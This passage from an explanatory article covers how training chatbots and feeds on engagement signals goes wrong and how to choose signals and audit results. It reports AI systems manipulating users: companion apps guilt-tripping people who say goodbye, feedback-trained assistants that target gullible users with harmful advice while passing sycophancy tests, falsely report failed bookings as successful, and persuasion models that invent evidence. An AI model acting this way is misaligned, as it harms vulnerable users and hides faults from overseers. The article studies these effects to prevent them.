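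Meta still used the two predictions as extra scores when it selected replies for the model to imitate. This optimises the signal less strongly than reinforcement learning, which would keep training the model towards replies that exploit the signal's biases.

Correcting the reward does not always correct the behaviour. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so that emoji could no longer raise the score. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. They attribute this to the chat model's tendency to copy the style of earlier messages, and now also clean up the conversations they train on.

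### Companion apps that delay goodbyes

Some companion apps already behave as one would expect if they had been trained to prolong conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o chat briefly with characters on each app, then sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 responses from each app and classified them by hand.

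| App | Manipulative responses to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other characters claimed that they would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described grabbing the user's arm. The paper's headline rate of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation. Including Flourish, the rate across all 1,200 responses is 31%.

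De Freitas and colleagues point out that most of these companies earn more when users stay longer. But the audit can't show that engagement training caused the responses. A language model playing a jealous lover might beg the user to stay because jealous lovers in fiction do. Chai had published a description of its engagement training two years earlier, yet it used these tactics least often of the five apps that used them. It may have changed its methods before the audit.

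In an experiment testing these tactics, 1,161 American adults chatted with a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. The companion replied at random with either a kind goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could stay for up to 10 more minutes. After the kind goodbye, they stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion wrote that it wanted to say "one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics also increased both time and messages, but by less.

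Anger helped to explain the extra messages under all five tactics, and curiosity helped to explain the effect of the "one more thing" message. Enjoyment did not explain the increase. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had replied to a manipulative message. Three quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite. One tried to reassure a companion that said it feared being left alone.

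A product team that counted messages would record all this as engagement. Chai's labelling would give a clingy reply a point if the user wrote back "I'm leaving now", but would give a kind goodbye nothing if the user left without replying.

In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say that they would stop using the app or criticise it to others. A company could therefore see a gain in a short A/B test but lose users later. However, this experiment measured only stated intentions. Participants in the live-chat experiment also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been more willing to stay than people who wanted to leave.

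### Return visits at OpenAI

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive and reflective selves, return visits are better evidence of value than time spent. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told them that this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

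In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". OpenAI adds that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and announces break reminders during long sessions.

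This argument is reasonable for a tool whose quality users can judge, but users may also return to a tool whose faults they don't notice. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had made users more likely to return each day in its A/B test.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since distressed people may turn to ChatGPT more often, but it makes frequent use poor evidence that someone is doing well.

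Neither source describes OpenAI training a model directly on return visits. The company compares a handful of finished versions, which applies much less optimisation pressure than reinforcement learning. The pressure can still accumulate over many updates if each winner becomes the starting point for the next update. It probably increased in October 2025, when daily users, a related measure, became an explicit target with a goal of 5% growth.

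### Manipulation in simulated conversations

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) used simulated users to test whether training a chatbot on users' reactions teaches it to manipulate people, a question the company results leave open. The experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training.

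In each round, the assistant talked to many simulated users. A language model took the user's point of view and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the assistant to make replies like those in the thumbs-up group more likely and those in the thumbs-down group less likely, and used the updated assistant in the next round.

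The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble, and in each one harmful behaviour emerged or increased within a few rounds.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful urge | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking help | Good news, although the booking tool had failed | Claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
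| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers so that the user would go ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Endorse even extreme views |

These runs assumed that all users would reward such replies, which is unrealistic for the therapy setting. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy runs with only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The assistant received a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as easily led and the others as independent. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

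In one demonstration, a restaurant owner asked for help with his temper. The assistant suggested exploring the causes of his anger when his profile described him as open to feedback, but told him to shout at his staff and family more often when the profile indicated that he believed the chatbot was infallible.

This targeting earns the highest possible total rating, because good advice pleases 98% of users and flattery pleases the rest. It is also hard to detect. A random sample of 100 conversations would include only about two gameable users, and the assistant's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

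The assistant could target gameable users even when the profile didn't mention gullibility. In further runs with equal numbers of gameable and other users, it learned to target people who liked red and spare those who liked blue. When both groups opened with identical messages, it told them apart by what they wrote next, but less accurately, turning harmful in about 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

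Williams and colleagues also tested common safeguards. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data had little effect on the harmful replies, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the assistant's scores on the public tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

Filtering the training data helped more. The researchers removed conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

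When the assistant helped users with bookings, the filter stopped it from inventing successful bookings, but the assistant began discouraging users from booking. It told someone who was considering a film festival pass that reading subtitles can be tiring, and suggested trying a shorter film first. The filter often missed this subtler tactic. A customer could also miss it, and never learn that the booking system was down.

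### How realistic the simulated users are

Unlike in real use, the simulation's booking tool always fails, risky choices consistently turn out well, and a language model rates every conversation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how common it is. An experiment with real users would be expensive and, in these settings, might be unethical.

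They also argue that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of real users reward harmful replies. They expect such a minority to exist because people like validation, rate replies before the consequences appear, and can't see everything an assistant does. An assistant can also target users more easily than it can target paid annotators, because it usually knows nothing about the annotators.

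A small minority of users can leave a lot of feedback. If 2% of the 100,000 hearts in Meta's earlier experiment came from gameable users, that would be 2,000 hearts. Even a much smaller percentage of users can be many people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people.

But the simulated users were unusually consistent. The gameable ones reliably approved of harmful encouragement, whereas a real person might welcome it one evening and resent it the next morning, and most real users never press a feedback button. The experiments don't show how inconsistent users could be before the targeting stopped working.

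Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms known to train on user feedback, including Chai. They suggest that engagement training could have contributed, but this is conjecture, since a chatbot without such training might also go along with a distressed user.

### Training to win over an audience

Other simulations reward a model for changing what people do or believe. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users.

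| Audience | Gain | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Voters | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media users | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The side effects appeared even when the models were told to remain truthful. The percentages are relative, so the near-tripling of disinformation on social media could mean a rise from 1% of posts to 3%, or from 20% to 58%.

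Fabrication is easier to measure when the model works from a fixed set of facts. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of criminal trials in London between 1674 and 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor. It was given a list of the evidence and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model, to convict. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction.

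Training made the prosecutor far more persuasive. With a juror who began at 10%, one model raised the probability by 37 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims in two tasks they had not practised, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

Honest methods could also earn the reward. Wei and colleagues found that logical argument, misrepresentation and invented evidence were all associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. The reward did not distinguish between them, so training could favour whichever was easiest to find. By the end of training, the prosecutor invented evidence in 73% of trials with a neutral juror and in nearly all trials with a sceptical one.

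Some of the claims the models invented were not deliberate lies, since the models sometimes accepted these claims when the researchers asked whether they were true. As training went on, the inventions became more obvious, but the models became worse at recognising them.

The juror was a language model, and people might respond to different tactics. When the same model checked the arguments for made-up claims, it flagged some in arguments that had persuaded it as a juror. Human readers can make a similar mistake when they follow an argument without checking its facts.

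The most effective remedy combined instructions about acceptable tactics, a few examples of honest persuasion and a penalty for dishonest tactics. With it, the small models balanced persuasiveness and honesty about as well as GPT-5.5. Training the models to recognise fabrications did not reliably make their persuasion more honest.

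## Choosing a better signal

Companies chose the signals that reward flattering replies, angry feeds and clingy chatbots, so one remedy is to choose different signals. A good signal closely reflects the target, here the user's benefit. It arrives soon enough to guide the next version, covers most users and outputs, costs little to collect, and is hard for users, suppliers and the model itself to game. It also keeps tracking the target after a company starts to optimise for the signal, which the company cannot tell in advance from ordinary logs.

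No common signal meets all six criteria. The entries in the table are rough judgements.

| Signal | Closeness to benefit | Delay | Coverage | Cost | Resistance to gaming | What happens when optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Low | Seconds | Nearly everything shown | Very low | Low | Misleading titles |
| Time spent | Low to medium | Minutes | Every session | Very low | Low | Padding, compulsive use |
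| Thumbs-up | Medium | Seconds | Often under 1% of outputs | Very low | Low | Flattery |
| Retained output | Medium | Minutes to months | All accepted output | Low | Medium | Safe or padded output |
| Surveys | Medium to high | Seconds to weeks | Far under 1% of outputs | Medium | Medium | Gains in short tests, long run unclear |
| Long-term retention | Medium | Weeks to months | All users, but not single outputs | High | Medium | Habit, and faults users don't notice |
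| Expert ratings | High for accuracy, low for taste | Days | Small samples | High | High | Output that looks good to experts |

The amount of output people keep, such as GitHub's count of retained characters, is a better signal than acceptance alone because it also reflects what they do after accepting it.

### Predicting satisfaction from a few thousand answers

Surveys ask people directly whether they are satisfied, but few people answer them, so platforms train models to predict the missing answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes this method for short videos. In randomly chosen viewing sessions, Facebook asks viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests on a five-point scale, then converts each rating to a yes or no. Facebook trains a small model to predict this answer from information its main ranking system already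 has, including predictions of what the viewer will do. It then applies this model to candidate videos for all users and moves videos up or down according to the predicted answer.

The small model can learn a lot from a few thousand answers because the main system has already learned from a vast number of reactions. The small model mostly has to learn how to weigh that system's predictions. But if the system can't distinguish two viewers, the small model predicts the same answer for both, even if only one of them regrets watching.

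Nonresponse can bias survey data before a model is trained on it. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and that fewer than 2% of viewers click on it. That gives at most about one answer per 10,000 views. The questionnaire appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so the answers also leave out videos that people skip immediately.

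Weighting can partly correct for uneven response rates. If frequent users answer 4% of surveys and occasional users answer 1%, the platform can count each occasional user's answer four times. *Retentive Relevance*, a study at Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, adjusts for age, region, activity and time on the platform. As with chat ratings, weighting doesn't correct for differences within each group between users who answer and users who don't.

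The predictions add their own errors. Meta's model classifies 71.5% of videos correctly, compared with 59.5% for the rule it replaced. Meta's other accuracy figures imply that about 39% of the rated videos were good matches, so a rule that rejected every video would have been right 61% of the time. Out of 1,000 rated videos, the new model would select about 411, including 260 good matches, and would miss another 133 good matches. Rare signals are especially hard to predict. *DrEM* (2026), a paper on video ranking, finds that predictions of rare reactions vary more, so they put two videos in the wrong order more often.

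At a workshop of experts on seven platforms, one platform reported that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*). If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, picking the top 1% of videos by predicted satisfaction raises average satisfaction by about 0.5 standard deviations, compared with 2.7 if the predictions were perfect.

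A company that wants to know only how satisfied its users are on average can correct the predictions with real answers:

corrected average = average prediction for all users + average of (real answer − prediction) among respondents

If the predictions average 4.2 stars but respondents' ratings are on average 0.3 stars lower than predicted, the corrected average is 3.9. The correction can be large. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), a language model's average predictions for a health survey differed from the real averages by up to 1.37 standard deviations. But the correction doesn't identify which videos the model misjudged, and it doesn't remove any bias in who responded.

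Despite these errors, survey-trained rankings have raised reported satisfaction in A/B tests. In Meta's test of more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.8%. In Kuaishou's seven-day tests, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.5–0.9% and "dissatisfied" ones fell by 0.7–1.1%. These were users' actual answers, so the rankings did more than raise a predicted score. But the companies measured success with the same kind of question they had used for training, so the tests don't show whether satisfied viewers were better off.

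The choice of question matters too. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions, each with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers. When people were asked how likely they were to return for similar posts, their answers raised the accuracy of predicting whether they came back the next day from 78% to 83%. Answers about whether the video was worth their time made no difference. Cunningham and colleagues note that "worth your time" is a low standard, which most videos meet. They also cite former Facebook employees who said the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation.

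### Expert ratings

Satisfied users can still be misinformed. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming the Earth is flat. For news and information, it therefore pays evaluators to judge videos and channels against published guidelines, with help from doctors on medical topics. The evaluators consider the speaker's expertise and reputation, and whether the content is misleading or could cause harm. YouTube then trains a model to imitate their judgements and uses it to score every video on the site.

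YouTube says that demoting "borderline" videos in 2019 cut by 70% the time Americans spent watching them when they were recommended from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. This shows that the demotion took effect, but not that the evaluators judged each video correctly. Expert ratings are also little help in predicting which comedian a viewer will enjoy.

### Waiting for long-term outcomes

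Long-term outcomes are often closer to what a company wants, but they arrive late and are hard to measure precisely. A standard approximation gives the number of users an A/B test needs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change d in the share p who return:

users per group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

If half of users normally return, detecting a rise of one percentage point takes about 40,000 users per group, and a rise of a tenth of a point takes about 4 million. Most changes to a feed have small effects on retention, so companies look for a signal that responds more strongly.

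Measures that show significant changes more often in experiments tend to track the long-term goal less closely. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern when comparing 70 measures across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. Weighted combinations of measures did better, and some were eight times as sensitive as the goal itself while consistently moving in the same direction.

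The best compromise depends on the size of the test. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, studied a Netflix programme that aims to increase plays and uses clicks as a proxy. It judges each new version by a weighted average:

decision score = a × (change in clicks) + (1 − a) × (change in plays)

Adding users reduces the random error in both measurements, but not the difference between clicks and plays. The best weight on clicks therefore fell as groups grew, from 100% with fewer than about 2 million users per group to 52% with 5 million and about 10% with 25 million. In simulations where the company looked only at the proxy, it approved more versions that had no effect on the goal when tests were larger, because larger tests detected smaller changes in the proxy.

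*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes how Spotify recommends new podcasts based on how much it expects people to listen over the next 60 days, without waiting 60 days to find out. A model learns from older podcasts how listening in the first days relates to the 60-day total. For a new podcast, it starts with a broad estimate and narrows it as each day's listening data arrives. The system keeps trying podcasts whose estimates are still uncertain, so a slow first day doesn't rule one out. In an A/B test, this method significantly outperformed a system that ignored the early evidence.

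Plays and 60 days of listening are still engagement signals. Waiting filters out content that people quickly abandon, but not habits they would like to break.

### Approval across divided groups

A feed can also favour posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls this "diverse approval" and describes a simple version, which scores each item by its approval in the group that likes it least. Suppose 90% of one political side and 30% of the other approve of one post, while 55% and 50% approve of a second. The first post has the higher average approval (60% against 52.5%), but the second ranks higher under this rule (50% against 30%).

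To use this signal in a feed, a platform sorts users into groups by their past behaviour or stated politics, predicts how much each group will approve of a post, and ranks posts higher if every group is likely to approve. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook study from 2020, which found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be more helpful and respectful. Ranking this way may lead people who want a wide audience to write more cautiously.

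In June 2025, X began a trial for ordinary posts. According to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025), X asked selected contributors to rate posts that were attracting early likes, so that it could develop an algorithm to find posts liked by people with different perspectives. X already uses a similar principle for Community Notes. Social Media Today reports that the ratings did not affect a post's reach during the trial.

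### Field tests of alternative feeds

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers there can control the whole ranking. William Brady and colleagues did this for a study published in *Nature* in 2026. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* and Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, describe the results. The researchers recruited 2,000 American Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans, and randomly gave each of them one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election:

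- an engagement feed, modelled on those of X and Meta
- a chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduced the prominence of very frequent and extreme posters

The study also analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. Across Bluesky, nearly a quarter of posts were political and 6% were toxic.

The engagement feed showed more toxic and political content than the chronological one. Northwestern University reports that the largest increases, in moral outrage and political content, were roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The 80% probably refers to outrage, because Kellogg Insight gives 57.3% for political posts after the election. People with the engagement feed also thought their network was more hostile to the other party. They were worse at judging how acceptable others found toxic posts, although the two articles differ on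 whether they overestimated or underestimated others' tolerance.

The diversified feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, before and after the election. After the election, people with the diversified feed also reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared.

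It is less clear why toxicity fell. Northwestern University says that the diversified ranking also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, while Kellogg Insight says that the ranking did not evaluate content. If it did screen for toxicity, the screening itself caused part of the reduction. Bluesky's users also lean left, and eight weeks around an election may not be typical.

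Other researchers have tested alternative rankings on larger platforms, using browser extensions to rearrange people's feeds. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), they moved hostile political posts up or down on X. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports 1,256 participants. Seeing more of these posts made people feel colder towards the other party, and seeing fewer made them feel about 2 points warmer on a 100-point scale.

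*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. It compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, which included adding reliable news, promoting constructive posts and demoting toxic ones. Overall, the alternatives reduced the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as it usually grows in two and a half years. They did not improve well-being or knowledge of the news.

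One alternative signal is diverse approval. A test of it replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. The estimated effect was a reduction in polarisation, but it was not statistically significant.

People also reported slightly worse experiences overall, by 0.04 standard deviations, which seems to conflict with the Bluesky result. The decline came mainly from the two alternatives that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest these additions may have displaced posts people valued. The comparisons also differ, since the extension changed feeds people already used, whereas everyone in the Bluesky study received a feed built by the researchers.

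### User controls and stated goals

Platforms could also let users say what they want through settings and buttons such as "see less like this". Cunningham and colleagues report that, apart from following accounts, no more than a few percent of users on most platforms use these controls. Between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had switched off the algorithmic feed. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them more prominent.

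The default setting strongly affects what people choose. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so. When it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that almost everyone wanted to see the numbers. The other 65% changed the setting back, so people do use a control when they dislike the default enough.

Negative feedback can improve a ranking even when users rarely give it. Facebook's users gave about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones, yet a model trained on signals such as clicking the "X" on a post raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. But people abuse such buttons, for example by reporting posts they disagree with to hide them from others. Some platforms respond by limiting how much any one user's reports count.

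Experts at the workshop suggested that an AI assistant could let people describe their goals in ordinary language, such as "more cooking, less politics". They doubted that many people would write whole sentences, since few even press a button.

### Whether every new signal fails in turn

Strathern's version of Goodhart's law suggests that replacing the signal is futile, because the new one becomes a target too. YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time supports this, since it solved one problem but created another. Surveys are also vulnerable, because a video could end by asking for five stars, and an assistant could learn to be more charming when a survey is likely to appear. Random sampling offers some protection, because nobody can choose to answer a survey thousands of times.

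No signal is immune, but a better one can withstand far more optimisation. In the earlier model of best-of-N selection, users reacted equally to quality q and agreeable tone b, and the value to the user was q − b²/2. Suppose a better survey question halves the influence of tone:

signal = q + b/2

With the original signal, value peaks at about 10 drafts and falls to −0.62 with 1,000. With the new signal, value is 1.44 with 1,000 drafts and starts to fall only after more than 100,000. The new signal still has a flaw, but a company that selects among a few dozen drafts would never reach the point where more selection does harm.

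### When combining signals helps

A company can also average several signals, which works well if their errors differ. Suppose each of k signals measures quality with an error as variable as quality itself, and the errors of any two signals have a correlation of c. Then:

share of a lead in the average signal that is real = 1 / (1 + c + (1 − c)/k)

| Signals averaged | Real share if errors are unrelated | Real share if c = 0.8 |
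|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 53% |
| 10 | 91% | 55% |

Ten signals that share a bias are worse than two with unrelated errors. Hearts, thumbs-up and return visits can all reward an assistant for agreeing with its users. When OpenAI tested its sycophantic update, users preferred its replies and came back more often, but these results were not independent confirmations. A fact-check by someone with no stake in the conversation would have added more evidence.

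A correlation between two signals may come from shared errors rather than from quality. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) finds that random errors in short-term measures correlate with those in the long-term outcome. For example, if one group in an A/B test happens to contain more enthusiastic users, its clicks and retention will both look better. A low correlation doesn't prove that combining the signals will help, because one of them may be mostly noise. The company has to compare each signal's errors against a measure closer to the target.

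### The commercial cost

Abandoning engagement ranking altogether substantially reduces how much people use a platform. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2020 experiments in which people with largely chronological feeds spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

Adding other signals to the ranking reduces engagement much less and sometimes increases it. Meta's survey-trained ranking raised total engagement by 5.2%, and Kuaishou's raised watch time by about 0.5%. In the test by Stray and colleagues, the alternative rankings reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X.

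Some of the benefits take longer to appear than a typical A/B test lasts, so a short test can easily lead a company to the wrong conclusion. Facebook removed many of its quality measures, such as those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and grown.

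Companies are more likely to launch and publicise changes that also help the business, so these examples probably understate how much a better signal can hurt it. A signal that benefits users without bringing them back is harder for a company to justify. In Meta's comparison, asking people whether a video was worth their time did not help to predict whether they would return, so a team that chose questions by how well they predicted retention would have little reason to keep that one.

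## Limiting optimisation and auditing the results

Optimising even a good signal can do harm if a company does it hard enough, and nobody can tell beforehand how much optimisation is safe. A company can limit the optimisation and regularly check the results against a measure it did not optimise.

### Holding back the optimisation

One way to limit optimisation is to give users' reactions a small weight relative to other rewards. The moderate version of Meta's assistant gave predicted hearts a weight of 0.1, against 0.7 for helpfulness. With those weights, training rewards a change that lowers helpfulness by one point only if it adds more than seven points of predicted hearts. Raising the weight on hearts to 0.3 reduces that threshold to about 2.3 points. A small weight therefore prevents large losses in helpfulness for small gains in hearts, but it doesn't discourage changes that leave the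 other scores unchanged. If a cheerful goodbye raises predicted hearts without affecting the helpfulness score, even a weight of 0.01 rewards adding one. A small weight also means users get less of whatever the signal measures correctly.

Developers usually combine the rewards with a penalty for drifting from the original model:

training objective = average reward − c × KL

The KL divergence is the average of ln(new probability / original probability) over the replies that the new model writes. In symbols, for a prompt x, an original model π₀ and a new model π:

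KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) × ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), summed over all possible replies y

The KL divergence between the original and trained models is zero if each reply has the same probability under both. If a prompt has only two possible replies, and training raises the probability of the flattering one from 10% to 50%, the divergence is 0.51. If training raises it to 90%, the divergence is 1.76.

The number c sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier model of drafts, users react equally to quality q and agreeable tone b, but the value to them is q − b²/2. The best policy under the penalty raises the averages of q and b by 1/c each, with these results:

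| Penalty (c) | KL divergence | Average signal | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | −0.50 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 8 | −4.50 |

A penalty of 1 is ideal here, while a penalty of 0.5 leaves users no better off than before training. The signal alone is not enough to tell which penalty is better. The penalty depends only on how far training moves the model from the original, so it limits improvements as well as faults and preserves any sycophancy the original had.

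Kwa and colleagues prove that a weaker KL penalty allows ever higher true value if the reward's errors are thin-tailed and independent of that value. Heavy-tailed errors can defeat the penalty because making a rare reply more common can add little to the KL divergence. Suppose the original model writes a certain reply one time in a million, and a fault in the reward model gives that reply a score of 1,000. Raising its probability to 1% adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence but about 10 points to the average reward.

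Training a separate model for every value of c takes a lot of compute. Khalaf and colleagues propose a less demanding approximation, Best-of-Poisson, which selects the best of a random number of drafts. If scores are evenly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average score. A developer can therefore try many optimisation strengths on one model and measure the results before training.

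A company can set a floor on helpfulness and maximise predicted hearts only among versions that stay above it, for example by raising the weight on helpfulness whenever the score drops too low. Unlike a fixed weight, a floor prevents a large gain in hearts from offsetting a large loss of helpfulness. A floor of 1.50 would have ruled out both of Meta's heart-trained versions, which scored 1.46 and 1.28. But training tends to push helpfulness down towards the floor, and the average score can stay above it while answers to medical questions get worse. The helpfulness score is also usually a reward model's prediction, which training can learn to exploit.

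With early stopping, the company saves copies of the model during training, measures each one with a better but more expensive test, and keeps the copy from before quality began to fall. This avoids the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. However, the company has to test every copy, and if the test is small, it can mistake noise for a peak. Khalaf and colleagues also describe cases where true value falls at first and then rises, so a company that stopped at the first decline would miss the later gain.

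A cap on the reward model's win rate, such as the 65% that Meta now aims for with its AI characters, guards against versions that the reward model can no longer score reliably. The cap may delay a real improvement, and it does not address the benefit gap.

The company can also keep a signal out of training and use it as a guardrail metric, as Cursor did when a falling rate of edits exposed a fault in its agent's reward. Training then doesn't directly push the model to manipulate the metric, but the model can't learn from the signal either. If the team repeatedly discards versions that score badly on the metric, it is still partly optimising for it.

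### Designing an audit

Choosing good settings for any of these restraints requires a way to measure benefit. For example, a company might train an assistant on thumbs-up ratings and audit it every three months.

An audit starts by defining an independent measure in writing, such as the share of answers that a qualified judge considers acceptable, meaning correct, relevant and honest about uncertainty. The judges should not be the users who gave the thumbs-up ratings, because their judgements may reflect the same preference for agreement. An AI judge trained on similar ratings has the same weakness.

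The company then draws a random sample of recent prompts that it has not used in training or in an earlier audit. The current version and an older reference version both write new answers to them. Judges see the answers in random order, without knowing which version wrote them or how highly the reward model scored them.

The number of judgements depends on the smallest decline that the company wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the 5% significance level, it needs:

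judgements per version ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall in the share of acceptable answers from 80% to 75% requires about 1,090 judgements per version, and detecting a fall to 77% requires about 2,940. At five minutes per judgement, auditing both versions would take about 180 hours in the first case and 490 in the second.

The formula assumes that each version answers different prompts. Giving both versions the same prompts is more efficient, because they tend to fail on the same hard ones. If the verdicts on the two answers have a correlation of 0.5, about 550 prompts are enough to detect the five-point fall. Careless judges make the fall harder to detect. If they are wrong 10% of the time in each direction, a real fall from 80% to 75% looks like a fall from 74% to 70%, and detecting it takes about 1,970 judgements per version instead of 1,090.

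The reference version should stay the same for several audits. Suppose each of five releases lowers the share by one percentage point. Detecting a single fall by comparing a release with the one before it would take more than 25,000 judgements per version, while detecting the combined fall by comparing the fifth release with the original would take about 1,090.

Next, the company compares the audit result with the optimised signal over the same period. If thumbs-up and acceptable answers rise together, training is probably still helping. If thumbs-up keep rising while acceptable answers level off or decline, the company has probably over-optimised. If both decline, the cause may be an ordinary fault, such as a broken search tool.

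Someone should also read the answers that the reward model scored highest, because the answers it overrates are concentrated there. Reading a hundred of the highest-scoring replies from Meta's assistant might have revealed the premature goodbyes before any user saw them.

Small groups need their own samples. Suppose the share of acceptable answers falls from 80% to 30% for 2% of users, as it might if the assistant learned to target gullible people. The overall share would fall by only one point, and a general audit of 1,090 answers would include about 22 from this group. A few dozen judgements per version from the affected group alone would reveal the problem, but it is hard to know which group to examine. The company could start by grouping users or conversations by age, topic, length of conversation and signs of distress. Testing 20 groups at the 5% level will produce about one false alarm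 on average, so the company should repeat any surprising result with new prompts.

Finally, the company decides before the audit which result will make it withdraw the new version. With 1,090 judgements per version, it could set the limit at a measured fall of 3.4 points. Sampling error would then trigger a rollback about one time in 40 when quality had not changed, and a real fall of five points would go undetected about one time in five. Setting the limit in advance matters because a team that has just seen good A/B results is likely to excuse a bad audit. OpenAI released its sycophantic update despite its testers' doubts, and has since promised to let behavioural problems block a launch.

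### Holdout groups and slow harm

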